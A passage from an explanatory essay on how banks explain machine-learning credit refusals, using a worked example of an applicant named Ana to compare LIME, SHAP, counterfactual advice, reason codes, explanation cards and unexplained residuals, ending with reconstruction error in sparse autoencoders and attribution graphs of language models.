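The simple formula's error is the squared gap between its output and the model's, with gaps for cases near Ana's counting most. Ribeiro and colleagues add a penalty for complexity, which in practice caps the number of inputs the formula may use. The bank then reads off the formula's coefficients, which are the points per unit of each input.

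For Ana, these would be close to 4 points per €1,000 of income, 5 per €1,000 of savings and −20 per missed payment, as long as the residual has no trend among applicants similar to her. Its ups and downs would then mostly cancel out over thousands of invented applicants. The bank could therefore recover something very like the postcard rule without knowing it existed. If the residual tended to rise with income among applicants similar to Ana, LIME would count that rise as part of the effect of income.

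LIME also works on text, where the program deletes words at random instead of changing numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a model that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME gave high importance to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The model had learned a quirk of the data that could not be seen from its accuracy. This discovery would help the model's developers fix it but would be of little use to a person affected by its decisions.

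Like a counterfactual search, LIME needs only the model's outputs. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree model in under three seconds on a laptop, with 5,000 invented cases. The bank can measure fidelity by checking how closely the simple formula matches the model's scores for the invented cases. If the model is highly nonlinear even for cases close to Ana's, no simple formula of this kind will fit well.

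LIME's coefficients come from a straight line fitted to the model around one applicant, and that line may not fit for someone unlike them. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) rejected LIME for refusal letters for this reason. The team worked on model risk at the American bank Wells Fargo and wanted to compare refused applicants with approved ones, who might be very different.

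### Dividing up one score

SHAP calculates how much each input moved a person's score away from the average. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases it on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work.

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. An employee may add a lot when working alone and very little when a colleague with the same skills is already there. To find a fair share, take every order in which the staff could arrive, note how much the profit rises each time this employee walks in, and average the rises. As a formula, the share of employee i is:

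φᵢ = sum over all groups S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of employees, |S| is the size of a group S, and v is the profit a group makes. The last bracket is the profit employee i adds to the group. The fraction before it is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

In SHAP, the inputs take the place of the employees and the score takes the place of the profit. But a model usually can't run with an input missing, so the bank has to substitute something for it. A common choice is to use other applicants' values and average the resulting scores. For a rule that just adds up points, this gives the same result as using the average value of the input.

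Suppose the bank's applicants on average earn €40,000, have €10,000 in savings and have missed 0.5 payments. The postcard rule gives this average applicant 400 + 160 + 50 − 10 = 600 points. The bank then replaces the averages with Ana's own figures, one at a time:

| | Explained part | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 600 | |
| Put in Ana's income, €30,000 | 560 | −40 |
| Put in her savings, €4,000 | 530 | −30 |
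| Put in her missed payment | 520 | −10 |

Three inputs can arrive in six orders, but all six give these contributions because the postcard rule adds each input's points regardless of the others. The general formula then reduces to the input's weight times its difference from the average, which for income is 4 × (30 − 40) = −40. If two inputs matter only in combination, the order affects their contributions, and averaging over the orders splits their joint effect between them.

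The contributions always add up to the difference between the average score and the person's score, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They also require that a missing input gets no credit, and that an input's contribution doesn't fall when the model changes so that the input matters more. They proved that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values meet all three requirements.

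The proof doesn't specify what should replace a missing input. Chen and colleagues compare 24 algorithms for estimating Shapley values, which differ partly in how they replace missing inputs, and warn that the choice of baseline strongly affects the result. If the bank compared Ana with someone who had no income, no savings and no missed payments, her income would contribute +120 points. Compared with the average applicant, it contributes −40. Both figures are correct, so after refusing Ana, the bank could correctly tell her either that her income had helped her or that it had hurt her.

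Because SHAP contributions add up exactly, they can also hide the residual. The figures above divide only the explained part. If the bank ran SHAP on its whole model, and the residual averaged zero across applicants, Ana's contributions would have to total −85 instead of −80. The extra −5 would be somewhere in the figures for income, savings and missed payments, and Ana would see nothing marked as unexplained.

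The computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Three inputs make 8 possible groups, while 30 make more than a billion, so software normally estimates the values or takes shortcuts. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, tries a sample of groups and fits a weighted formula much as LIME does. It needs only the model's outputs. Tree SHAP is much faster, but it works only on models made of decision trees and needs access to the trees. A bank with its own gradient-boosting model can use Tree SHAP, but an outside auditor who can only submit files and read the scores can't.

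None of these contributions involves the threshold. Ana's add up to −80 because she is 80 points below the average, although the threshold is only 550. Someone whose contributions added up to −40 would score 560 before the residual and probably get the loan. SHAP therefore shows how Ana differs from the average applicant in ways the model counts, which doesn't quite explain why the bank refused her.

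### From contributions to a refusal letter

An American lender has to reduce all this to a few phrases, which the industry calls reason codes because the software typically stores each standard phrase under a code. For the postcard rule, the lender can compare points, as in the Regulation B example. Nair and colleagues developed a procedure for models too complex for this comparison.

First, the lender picks a reference, a real or invented applicant whom the model would approve. It then uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and the reference's score among the inputs, filling in missing inputs with the reference's figures. The lender groups related inputs, such as several measures of credit history, into a single factor that it can name in a letter. It ranks the factors by how much they lowered the applicant's score and keeps the top few, usually no more than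 four, as CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* advises. Finally, it replaces each factor with its standard phrase.

The reasons in Ana's letter depend on the reference. Compared with applicants who only just passed, as in the earlier example, she loses 20 points on income and 10 on savings, so the letter gives two reasons. Compared with the average applicant, she also loses 10 points on the missed payment, which becomes a third reason.

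Nair and colleagues note that lenders commonly use a reference whose figures are close to the best possible, and suggest that something like the median would be more reasonable. They also consider a counterfactual, the nearest point at which the applicant would have passed. This reference would help the applicant most, but it differs from person to person, which makes it harder to explain to many customers. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues for a reference close to the threshold, because the letter is supposed to explain why the lender refused someone instead of approving them.

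The choice of comparison group can change the main reason for a large share of applicants. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) trained gradient-boosting models on simulated credit files and explained 2,000 refusals. They compared each refused applicant first with a random selection of people who had only just passed, and then with those among them whom the model treated most similarly to the applicant. The main reason changed in 32% of cases between the two comparisons. It changed in about 7% when they kept the same comparison group but replaced the trained model with the true formula behind the simulation.

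One applicant, chosen because the change was especially large, had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the available credit limit. The random group also used 53% on average, but only about half had any late payments, so late payments were the main reason for the refusal. Everyone in the similar group had late payments, but they used only 27% of their limits, so credit use became the main reason, even though the applicant's file and the model were the same.

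The letter leaves out much of the information in the ranking. Ana might read "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", one of the phrases on the regulation's sample form, followed by something similar about her savings. She wouldn't learn that she lost twice as many points for income as for savings, how far she was from the threshold, or whom the bank had compared her with. Barocas and colleagues contrast such phrases with a counterfactual like "Had you earned $5,000 more, your request for credit would have been approved". The letter also has no phrase for the −5. The bank includes the −5 in the named factors if it divides up its whole model's score, and leaves it out if it divides up only the postcard rule.

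Listing only the top few factors can also leave out the most useful one. Shanklin and colleagues point out that when two factors hurt an applicant only in combination, Shapley values assign half the effect to each. Both may then rank too low to appear in the letter, even if correcting either one would have helped more than correcting anything listed.

### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

SHAP is the most common of these methods. According to *Explainability*, it has largely replaced LIME because its results are more stable, though developers still use such tools mainly to find faults in their own models. *midr* (2025), which presents another way to break down a model's predictions, calls the Python package shap the most widely recognised implementation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) also counts SHAP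 among the most widely used methods, and treats counterfactuals as the other main candidate for explaining decisions to the public, particularly in lending, where people want to know what to change.

It is harder to tell what lenders do. Wells Fargo filed a patent application for the procedure that Nair and colleagues designed. Shanklin and colleagues list several other tools for writing refusal notices, but the makers of those tools have published less detail about how they work. In 2019, Barocas and colleagues thought it was unclear whether lenders even used the two methods that the official commentary suggests. Lenders don't have to name their method in the notice, so Ana probably couldn't tell from her letter how the bank had arrived at its reasons.

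## When does a computed explanation mislead?

Suppose Ana's bank reruns its whole model on altered copies of her file until one passes. That copy differs from her file only in having €11,000 in savings, €7,000 more than she has. Its explained part is 555, its residual is still −5, and it scores exactly 550. The bank advises Ana to save another €7,000. This is accurate for that copy, but Ana's file will probably never match it. Saving the money may take her years, and by then she may have saved a little extra or be earning a little more. The advice will mislead her if the model refuses her file because of such changes, when she would reasonably expect it to approve.

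### What Ana will assume

Günther and colleagues describe three things a rejected applicant is likely to infer from such advice. In the table, x is Ana's current file, x′ is the copy that passed, and f is the bank's model. A "box" around a file is the set of files in which each input is a little higher or lower.

| Assumption | What Ana would believe | Formal condition |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Saving more than €7,000 is also fine | f(x′ with any larger savings) ≥ 550 |
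| Stability of the counterfactual | The advice survives small changes in her other details | f(z) ≥ 550 for every file z in some box around x′ |
| Stability around the input | People much like her would get the same advice | f(z) < 550 and f(z + (x′ − x)) ≥ 550 for every file z in some box around x |

If the bank lent on the postcard rule alone, extra savings could never hurt. The residual removes that assurance, because it can change from one file to the next. Suppose it takes these values near the copy that passed:

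| Savings | Income | Explained part | Residual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €11,000 | €30,000 | 555 | −5 | 550 |
| €12,000 | €30,000 | 560 | −12 | 548 |
| €11,000 | €31,000 | 559 | −10 | 549 |

In the second row, Ana saves €1,000 more than the bank advised, and the bank refuses her. In the third, she follows the advice exactly but gets a small pay rise, and the bank also refuses her. The advice can also fail for someone similar. An applicant who already has €5,000 in savings but otherwise matches Ana would reach €12,000 by saving another €7,000, and would score 548.

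Even if the residual stayed at −5 everywhere, the advice would leave Ana no margin. A search for the smallest change stops as soon as it reaches the threshold, so she would fail again if her income dropped by just €250.

Larger models can have much more irregular boundaries between approval and refusal. Günther and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether people in California had a high income, and plotted its boundary. At one point on the plot the prediction was favourable, but it became unfavourable again for anyone who worked longer hours.

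### What an explanation rules out

Ana can't see the boundary and has only the bank's letter. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows what a person in her position can conclude with certainty.

The definition starts with every model that Ana thinks the bank might be using. Once she knows her score, she can cross out the models that would have scored her differently, and the explanation may let her cross out more. The explanation is informative if this second round of crossing out narrows down how the model could treat other people. More precisely, there must be some chance of drawing a random list of other applicants for which the explanation rules out a pattern of scores that was possible before it.

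If the bank might be using any continuous formula at all, its letter to Ana fails this test. The letter fixes the outcome for only two files, hers and the copy with €11,000 in savings. Whatever scores we assign to any hundred other applicants, a flexible enough formula can match them as well as the two outcomes in the letter. The letter therefore rules out no pattern of scores for those applicants. Collecting more letters doesn't help, because the same argument works for any finite number of them.

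The letter becomes informative if Ana knows that the model is simple. A decision tree with at most three yes-or-no questions on any path has at most eight end points, so it can give at most eight different scores. Ana and the copy that passed must reach different end points, which leaves fewer for everyone else.

The bank could also guarantee that no smaller change would have worked. Ana would then know that the model refuses every file closer to hers than the copy that passed, which is informative even if the model is very complex. But in practice, search programs look for an approved file close to the original without proving that it is the closest. Even with the guarantee, Ana would learn little about which other changes would get her approved, which is what she needs to know.

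SHAP requires a different argument, because it mixes Ana's figures with other people's. Her contributions depend only on the model's average score and on files that share at least one exact value with hers. If every input is continuous, practically no other applicant shares a value with her. A deep enough tree could then give any list of other applicants any scores without changing Ana's contributions. The proof doesn't quite cover her file, because she has exactly one missed payment, as do many other applicants.

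Another result comes close to describing Ana's bank. It concerns a straight-line rule with small wiggles added, and an explanation that gives the slope at one person's file, meaning how fast the score rises with each input. The slope would be informative if the rule were only a straight line, but adding wiggles makes it uninformative, because even a tiny wiggle can be steep.

The test is demanding because only what Ana can conclude with certainty counts. Banks seldom use bizarre formulas, so she could reasonably infer that hers probably doesn't. Günther and colleagues leave this kind of probabilistic reasoning to future work. They also accept that uninformative explanations can still give useful hints to a developer looking for faults. Unlike Ana, though, a developer can check a hint by running the model.

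### Contributions that fit opposite models

The bank might send Ana SHAP contributions instead of advice. In the earlier example, her income contributed −40 points compared with the average applicant. She would naturally infer that earning more would raise her score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for moderately flexible models this inference can be no better than a guess.

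Their theorem applies to SHAP and to any other method with two properties. The first is completeness, the adding-up property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. The second is linearity, which requires that if a model only adds up separate points for each input, an input's contribution depends only on its own points.

The theorem also assumes that the model can join straight-line pieces that slope in different directions, as ordinary neural networks can, and that some people in the comparison group have values outside the range in question. If Ana asks about incomes near €30,000, for example, some applicants must earn noticeably more or less.

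The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two models that differ only in the points they give for income:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Points at €30,000 | 120 | 120 |
| Points at €31,000 | 124 | 116 |
| Average points across all applicants | 160 | 160 |
| SHAP contribution of Ana's income | −40 | −40 |

Model A is the postcard rule. Model B takes points away as income rises just above €30,000, then adds them steeply at higher incomes, so that the average is still 160. SHAP compares Ana's 120 points with that average, so it gives −40 for both models. A €1,000 pay rise would help her under Model A and hurt her under Model B, but nobody can tell from the −40 which model the bank uses. The general proof uses the same method. Whatever the model does near Ana, one can change it elsewhere until the contribution equals any chosen number.

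A proof that such models exist doesn't show that training produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one of credit applications. They used several methods to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and checked the predictions by rerunning the networks. SHAP was about as accurate as guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data like a bank's, but nobody could have known in advance when.

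Günther and colleagues found a misleading explanation in a gradient-boosting model that predicted heart disease. Among patients similar to one man, the contribution SHAP assigned to age rose with age, which suggested the model would give him a higher risk if he were older. When they changed only his age and reran the model, his predicted risk fell. Changing his age had also changed the contributions of his other inputs, which the plot for age didn't show.

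Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model enough times to find out. They calculated that about 20,000 runs would be enough for one demanding test with ten inputs. Ana's question, whether saving more could hurt her, is much easier to answer. The bank could raise the savings figure it enters into the model in steps of €100 and compare the scores.

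Retraining a model can also change how its inputs rank. Income and savings tend to rise together, so of two equally accurate models, one can rely more on income and the other more on savings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful to each model, stay the same from one model to the next, and put every pair in order. When two models differ in this way, a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the models unless it leaves income and savings tied. If the bank retrained its model on similar data, the first reason in Ana's refusal letter could become the second, though nothing about her had changed.

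### When explanations disagree

People who use these methods at work had noticed this problem years earlier. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods give conflicting explanations. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

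Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One dataset, with seven inputs, came from COMPAS, the tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applications with 20 inputs. In a follow-up survey, the researchers showed about two dozen people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

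Some of these conflicts are harmless. LIME's +4 points per €1,000 of Ana's income and SHAP's −40 have opposite signs, but they measure different things. A bank could still mislead Ana by picking one of the two and calling it the reason for the refusal.

When two methods explain a decision in similar ways, their agreement is only weak evidence that the explanations are accurate, because both may leave out what mattered. The evidence is even weaker if developers trained the model to make the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to do this, which could spare a bank questions about conflicting explanations.

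### Models that pass inspection

Unlike the cases so far, *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) considers what a dishonest company could hide. The researchers built models that decided purely on race or, for German loan applicants, purely on gender, and then disguised them. LIME and SHAP rerun a model on invented files, many of which look unlike any real person's, so the disguised models discriminated against real people but applied a harmless rule to files that seemed invented.

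In the simplest version of the test, LIME ranked the harmless input first for every case checked in two crime datasets and for 91% of the loan applicants. The disguise kept race or gender out of first place in SHAP's rankings in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. It was less successful against SHAP at preserving the original decisions, which the disguised models reproduced only 75% to 91% of the time.

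A disguise designed for LIME didn't work against SHAP, so a company would have to know which method an inspector was going to use. *SHLIME* (2025) has since proposed a defence against such attacks. A regulator with a list of real decisions can also see, without computing any explanation, that a lender deciding purely on gender approves one sex and refuses the other. The court-appointed expert in the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case asked for similar evidence, the scores of other real people. The experiment is therefore a strong reason not to accept innocent-looking explanations as evidence that a model is fair, but it doesn't show that discrimination is undetectable.

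### Choosing the convenient explanation

A bank can mislead Ana without disguising anything, because a refusal usually has many true explanations and the bank can choose which one to give her. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou note that even a single method can give several. For example, the counterfactual search found that more savings, more income or a little more of both would have reversed Ana's refusal.

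Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, warn against exploiting the freedom to choose among explanations. They compare doing so to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses of the same data and publishes only the one that gives a striking result. The result may be correct, but readers don't know how the researcher selected it. A bank could likewise generate dozens of counterfactuals and send the one that suits it best.

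Suppose again that Ana's missed payment really belongs to another customer with the same name. Advice to save €7,000 would be true and practical, but it would give her no reason to check her payment record, so the bank would avoid a complaint. A bank that sells savings accounts has a further motive to give this advice, and advertising could create other motives. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* proposes funding explanations by combining them with targeted advertising, though it calls the idea a double-edged sword.

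Sullivan and Kasirzadeh criticize recourse explanations in general, which companies select because the person can act on them. Even a well-meaning bank that selects explanations this way will tend to leave out whatever Ana can't change, however much it affected her score. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that explanations should aim at understanding instead. To do that, Ana's bank would first tell her how all three inputs and the residual affected her score, and only then suggest what she could change.

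This would at least draw her attention to the missed payment. But the bank would still decide what she needs to understand, and it can't explain a residual it doesn't understand. Huang and Grote would give affected people some of that choice by letting them test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. Ana could then ask what would have happened without the missed payment, even if the bank didn't want to discuss it.

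### Stating where the advice holds

Explanation Cards, which Günther and colleagues proposed in 2026, address Ana's three assumptions more directly. A card pairs an ordinary explanation with a plain statement of where it holds and what the reader shouldn't conclude from it. The company has to work out these limits in advance, so the applicant doesn't have to guess.

The loan example uses a decision tree trained on old German credit data, with amounts in Deutschmarks. The applicant has no savings, and the advice on the card is to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. The advice holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Changes to the applicant's housing or other loans make no difference, but changes to other details, such as job or number of dependants, may alter the decision. According to the card, applicants under 26.5 years old who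 have no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings would also be refused and get the same advice.

A decision tree makes these limits easy to find. Each end point of the tree covers all the files that meet the same conditions, such as "savings above 100 marks" and "no checking account". The program finds the end point that the advised file reaches and lists the conditions that lead there. Every file that meets them is also approved. To find the similar applicants, the program looks for people who would be refused now but would reach that end point by making the same change.

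The warning about checking accounts is useful because someone who opens a savings account might well open a checking account on the same visit, and few people would guess that this could affect the loan. Opening the checking account only ends the guarantee, since the applicant would reach a different part of the tree, which might also lead to approval.

The card also solves the mathematical problem. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with a region of stability is informative even if the model could be any continuous formula, because it settles the outcome for a whole group of possible applicants. Monotonicity alone isn't enough, since it covers only files identical to the advised one in every other input. The proof holds for any region, even one too small for anyone to aim for, so the card has to state the region's size.

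The bank still chooses which counterfactual to put on the card, so it can choose the convenient one. The loan card still says that the system refused the applicant "because" of a lack of savings, although a counterfactual shows only that more savings would have been enough for approval. The applicant also has to trust that the bank has calculated the region correctly. Anyone who has the model can check this if it is a single decision tree, but with hundreds of trees or a neural network it is much harder to prove that the region contains no refusals, and testing a sample of files could miss one.

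A card can reveal a strange rule without justifying it. Another of their examples advises someone with a bachelor's degree to get a master's and work 32 hours a week instead of 25 to get a prediction of high income. The advice holds only if the person's education goes no further than a master's degree. It is hard to see why a doctorate should put the prediction in doubt. A person who received this card could fairly ask the company to defend the rule, which the advice alone would not have revealed.

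Cards also describe only the current model. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, point out that if many applicants follow the same advice, the data changes, and a model refitted to the new data may no longer reward what they did. A bank could deal with this by promising to honour the card for a set period, but it would have to decide to make that promise, since a calculation can't commit the bank to anything.

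Ana's bank could write her a useful card without explaining the residual. If her savings reach €13,000, her income is at least €30,000 and she has no more than one missed payment on file, the explained part of her score will be at least 565. Even the worst possible residual, −15, would leave her with 550. She could save more, earn more or clear the missed payment without putting the loan at risk. She would have to save another €9,000 instead of €7,000, but the advice would not depend on the residual staying at −5. The bank can make this promise only if it knows that the residual never falls below −15 for any file she might end up with.

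## What is the unexplained residual, and how large is it?

Ana's bank can promise that its advice will hold because it knows how large the residual can get, even though nobody can say what produces it. For a file x, the final score f(x) is the sum of the explained part g(x) and the residual r(x):

f(x) = g(x) + r(x)

For Ana, this is 515 = 520 − 5. The equation is true of any model and any explanation because the residual is whatever the explanation leaves over, so it changes with the explanation. If the bank told Ana about her income and savings but not her missed payment, its explanation would account for 540 points and the residual would be −25.

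The bank can calculate the residual, the exact number of points it can't explain, for any applicant by running its model, applying the postcard rule and subtracting the rule's score from the model's.

### When the explained part settles the decision

If an applicant's explained part is below 550, only a positive residual large enough to close the gap can turn the refusal into an approval. If the explained part is above 550, only a negative residual larger than the surplus can turn the approval into a refusal. The explained part therefore settles the decision whenever

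|r(x)| < |g(x) − 550|

The vertical bars give the size of each number, ignoring its sign. Ana's explained part is 30 points below the threshold and no residual exceeds 15, so the postcard rule alone is enough to refuse her, whatever her residual is. The rule alone also decides the outcome for everyone whose explained part is below 535 or at least 565.

The test is cautious. With the shorter explanation that omits the missed payment, Ana fails it because her residual of −25 is larger in size than the 10 points between 540 and the threshold. But the residual lowers her score further, and the explained part alone would have led to a refusal.

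Ben, another applicant, has a higher income than Ana and no missed payments.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Income | €30,000 | €35,000 |
| Savings | €4,000 | €4,000 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 |
| **Explained part** | **520** | **560** |
| Distance from the threshold | 30 below | 10 above |
| Residual | −5 | −15 |
| **Final score** | **515** | **545** |

The bank refuses Ben too. As with the earlier applicant who scored 548, the residual alone causes the refusal.

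### Why a good average doesn't help Ben

Developers often judge an explanation by how much of the variance in a model's scores it accounts for. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Suppose the bank's scores have a standard deviation of 60, which makes their variance 60², or 3,600. If the residual is equally likely to fall anywhere between −15 and +15, its variance is the width of that range squared, divided by 12:

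30² ÷ 12 = 75

75 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 2%

The postcard rule therefore explains about 98% of the variance. That figure is accurate, but it compares the residual with the spread of everyone's scores. Ben's refusal depends on how his own residual compares with the 10 points he had to spare.

The bank could instead count the decisions that the residual changes. Suppose the explained parts follow a bell curve around the average applicant's 600 points, and the residual is unrelated to them. About 1,400 of 10,000 applicants would then have an explained part within 15 points of the threshold. The residual would reverse the decision for about 350 of them, and slightly more than half of those 350 would be refused, as Ben was. So an explanation that accounts for 98% of the variance would give the wrong outcome for roughly one applicant in 28.

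### When a simple formula stands in for the model

If a lender can't state the rule its model follows, it has to use an approximation, called a surrogate, as the explained part. LIME's simple formula is one example. The residual is then the surrogate's error in approximating the model.

LIME's measure of fidelity averages the error over thousands of invented applicants, so it has the same weakness as the 98% figure. The lender also has no guaranteed limit on the error like ±15. It can calculate the error for each file it tests, but an untested file may have a much larger one. For a decision it has already made, though, the lender can run the applicant's file through both the model and the surrogate and check whether the outcomes differ.

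SHAP's contributions always add up to the person's exact score, but they leave a residual when someone uses them to predict how changing an input would affect that score.

### Effects that belong to two inputs at once

Suppose another lender's model deducts 24 points when an applicant's income and savings are both low, and nothing when only one is. If SHAP compares a refused applicant with someone who has plenty of both, it splits the penalty evenly and gives each input −12.

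Fixing either input removes the full 24-point penalty, but an applicant who is 20 points short would infer from the contributions that saving more can't be enough, since low savings account for only 12 points. The contributions add up to the exact total, but each understates the effect of fixing its input by 12 points.

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to measure what this even split leaves out. The method records how much the score changes when an input is added to each possible group of the other inputs. In the 24-point example, adding the low income changes the score by 0 if the low savings are absent and by −24 if they are present. The Shapley residual measures how far an input is from having the same effect in every group, and it is zero only if the effect is constant. The method can also treat several inputs as one. If income and savings each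 have a residual but the pair together has none, they interact only with each other.

Interactions between features can hide discrimination. Kumar and colleagues describe a hypothetical university that admits applicants based only on gender and department. It rejects a woman from a department where it would have admitted a man. Being a woman raises the score by 1 point on average across departments but lowers it by 1 in the department she chose. SHAP averages the two effects and gives her gender a contribution of 0. The Shapley residual would not be zero, so an auditor would have reason to look further.

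They found a similar cancellation in a real dataset, using a small decision tree that predicted whether an office was occupied. One particular light reading raised the estimated probability by 16 percentage points when the hour was unknown, but lowered it by 24 when the hour was known to be 10. The contribution assigned to light was close to zero, even though light strongly affected the prediction. The calculation needs the value of every possible group of inputs, which limits it to about 20 or 30 inputs. Nobody has yet tested whether people make better decisions when they see these residuals.

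Günther and colleagues prove when a sum of separate effects comes close to the truth. They look at a group of similar people and ask how much an input's SHAP contribution varies among those who share the same value of that input. Any such variation must come from the other inputs. If its average variance is at most ε for every input, then a sum of d curves, one for each input, reproduces the model within that group with

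mean squared error ≤ d² × ε

Suppose each contribution typically varies by 2 points, so that ε is 4. With three inputs, the limit is 9 × 4 = 36, or a typical error of 6 points. With 20 inputs, the limit is 400 × 4 = 1,600, or a typical error of 40 points, which is too loose to help a lender much. The real error may be far smaller, and the lender can estimate it by fitting the curves and comparing their total with the model's scores.

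This is still an average over a group, so even if the typical error is 6 points, Ben's could be 10 or more. The Explanation Card that Günther and colleagues designed for doctors comes closer to what he needs. It covers the 50 patients most similar to the one in question and shows the largest and smallest changes in predicted risk from changing their ages. A doctor can see the worst case among those patients as well as the trend, although a patient outside the group might differ more.

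### Side channels

Some developers add a residual on purpose. A concept bottleneck model first estimates named concepts, then bases its output only on those. Given a photo, it might detect whiskers and a tail and classify the animal as a cat. The named concepts rarely include everything useful, so these models tend to be less accurate than unrestricted ones. To recover accuracy, developers often add a side channel, which carries unlabelled information past the concepts to the final step. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one design that adds the output of a separate, opaque predictor to a score based on concepts, much as Ana's bank adds its residual to the postcard rule.

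Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model relies on its side channel. They replace the channel's contents with something that doesn't depend on the individual case and count how often the decision stays the same. Ana's bank would score about 96% on this measure, because setting every residual to zero would change about 350 of 10,000 decisions. Unlike the share of variance, this figure takes the threshold into account.

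When Debot and Marra trained several such models purely for accuracy, the models relied heavily on their side channels, even on a task where the named concepts contained all the necessary information. Debot and Marra also point out that a readable final step guarantees very little. A model could put the answer itself into the side channel and then copy it out, and that last step would be easy to follow without explaining how the model reached the answer.

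A penalty during training can discourage this. The researchers trained a model to judge whether the person in a celebrity photo was young. With the penalty, the model relied mostly on named concepts such as grey hair, and its accuracy was 84.75%, compared with 84.94% without the penalty. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead switches off the side channel at random during training, so that the model learns to work without it. The side channel then mainly helped with categories that the concepts couldn't predict.

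### Residuals inside large language models

Suppose the bank also used a large language model to read the letters that applicants send with their forms. Each layer of the model produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can read every number, but few correspond to anything recognisable on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each pattern, or feature, matches an idea a person would recognise. The sum of the features is the explained part. The residual is the difference between that sum and the original list, called the reconstruction error.

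The overall share of variance explained can hide a large residual. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on ten openly available models. For one of them, Qwen-2.5-7B, the features explained 99.96% of the variance, but because of a few very large values, nearly all of that variance lay along a single direction, which was easy to reproduce. Outside that direction, the autoencoder left 33% of the variance unexplained. Across the models they tested, this figure ranged from 12% to 33%.

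The same thing could happen with loans. Suppose Ana's bank gave existing customers, who make up half its applicants, an extra 1,000 points and raised their threshold by 1,000. No decision would change. But the scores would vary so widely that the postcard rule and the bonus together would explain 99.97% of the variance, even though Ben's residual would still be −15.

Features can also interact, as income and savings did. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested how well the effects of individual features predict the effect of changing several at once. On one set of exam questions, predictions based only on the separate effects left an estimated residual of 0.64. Allowing for pairs of features reduced it to 0.39. In another comparison, autoencoders that reconstructed the activations more accurately were no better at predicting the combined effects.

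In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how features influence one another on the way to a particular output. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that uses features to imitate part of the calculation in every layer of a language model. They then drew the influences between features in a diagram called an attribution graph. Wherever the features did not fully reproduce the model's real activations, the researchers added an error node containing the difference.

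Features and error nodes together reproduce the model's output exactly, just as 520 and −5 add up to 515. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that this holds only for the text under study, because the error nodes are specific to it. Removing error nodes of this sort severely disrupts the model, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

Ameisen and colleagues reported an average reconstruction error of about 11.5% for a small research model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. Small errors can add up from layer to layer. When the small model ran on the features alone, without error nodes, it produced the same next word, or piece of a word, as the original on only half of the test texts. These were texts where the original was right but not very confident. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also distinguishes how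 accurately features reproduce activations from how well they can replace the model, and shows that features can do better on one measure than on the other.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines scores for the graphs themselves. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the input text to the output entirely through features. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring the share of the input to each important node that comes from features. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, the replacement score was 0.61 and the completeness score was 0.80. By the replacement score, which is the stricter measure, error nodes were responsible for 39% of the influence on the output.

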